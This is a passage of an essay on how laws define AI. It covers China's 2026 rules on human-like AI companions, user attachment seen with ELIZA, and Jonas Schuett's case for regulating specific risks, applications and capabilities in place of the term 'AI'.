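In China, resemblance to a person can itself bring a service under regulation. The country's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The draft covered services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles, and interact with users emotionally. It would have required providers to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and to avoid designing services to replace social contact or encourage dependence.

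Minsky's definition used a comparison with people to identify intelligence, while the Chinese draft uses likeness to people to identify a hazard. People may trust, obey or grow attached to something because it seems human. The draft would cover a small model that plays a girlfriend but not a model trained with 10^26 operations that only proves theorems, so training compute would be almost useless for deciding which models such a rule covers. The OECD removed "human-defined" from its definition, but the Chinese drafters could not remove their reference to people, because the risk comes from how people react to a human-like machine.

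The boundary is still difficult to draw. A customer-service program that apologises for a late parcel imitates a human style of communication, but few people would call the exchange emotional. ELIZA had no real personality, yet Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it alone, so removing a chatbot's name and life story might not stop users from becoming attached to it. A test based on users' behaviour, such as hours of use or signs of distress when the service is unavailable, would measure the hazard more directly. But providers could apply it only after people had started using the service, and they would have to watch their users closely.

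### Leaving "AI" out of the law

Schuett argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, later revised) that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope, whereas Krafft and colleagues assume that regulation requires an agreed definition of it. He says legislators should decide which risks they want to reduce, then name the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that cause them. He quotes the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who want "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" rather than rules that decide whether a car is a robot.

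Schuett uses EU law, American law and good legislative practice to derive six requirements for a legal definition. For instance, the EU's principle of proportionality forbids over-inclusive rules, and the American vagueness doctrine forbids laws whose meaning people have to guess. He then judges existing definitions of AI and his three alternatives against these requirements, and concedes that the judgements are subjective.

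| Requirement | Definitions of AI | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

None of the alternatives avoids under-inclusion, so Schuett recommends combining them. His example is a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have labelled. The combination is precise and avoids covering harmless systems, but each added condition is also another way for a system to fall outside the rule. If a police force switched to a program that learned without labels, the rule would no longer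 apply, even though a wrongful arrest would do just as much harm. The rule would protect people better without the supervised learning condition.

Schuett expects the objection that many laws use vague words and courts manage to apply them. He replies that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is near the extreme, and that leaving the definition to judges would only change who has to solve the problem. He also rejects the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act as a counterexample. The proposal did define AI, but he calls the definition an "empty shell" because an annex of techniques and a list of high-risk uses determined what the Act covered.

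The final Act has no such annex, so its general definition now has to settle which software counts as AI. One result is the dispute over logistic regression in credit scoring. That dispute supports Schuett, because nobody would need to ask what the software infers if the Act simply covered software that evaluates people's creditworthiness.

His proposal works less well for general-purpose models. A legislator cannot list all the applications of a model that can write software, give medical advice and plan an experiment, and the model may have risks that nobody has thought of. A broader term gives regulators some authority over new uses while the legislature catches up. Defining risks also does not stop organisations from misclassifying their own systems, as California's empty inventory of high-risk systems suggests.

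In his discussion of AGI, Schuett doubts that anyone can define general intelligence precisely enough for a law. He suggests regulating capabilities that might lead to it, such as "recursive self-improvement", which he defines as an agent's ability "to iteratively improve its own performance". A spam filter that learns from each user's corrections arguably does that too, so the definition would need a threshold, such as how much a system improves and how little people contribute.
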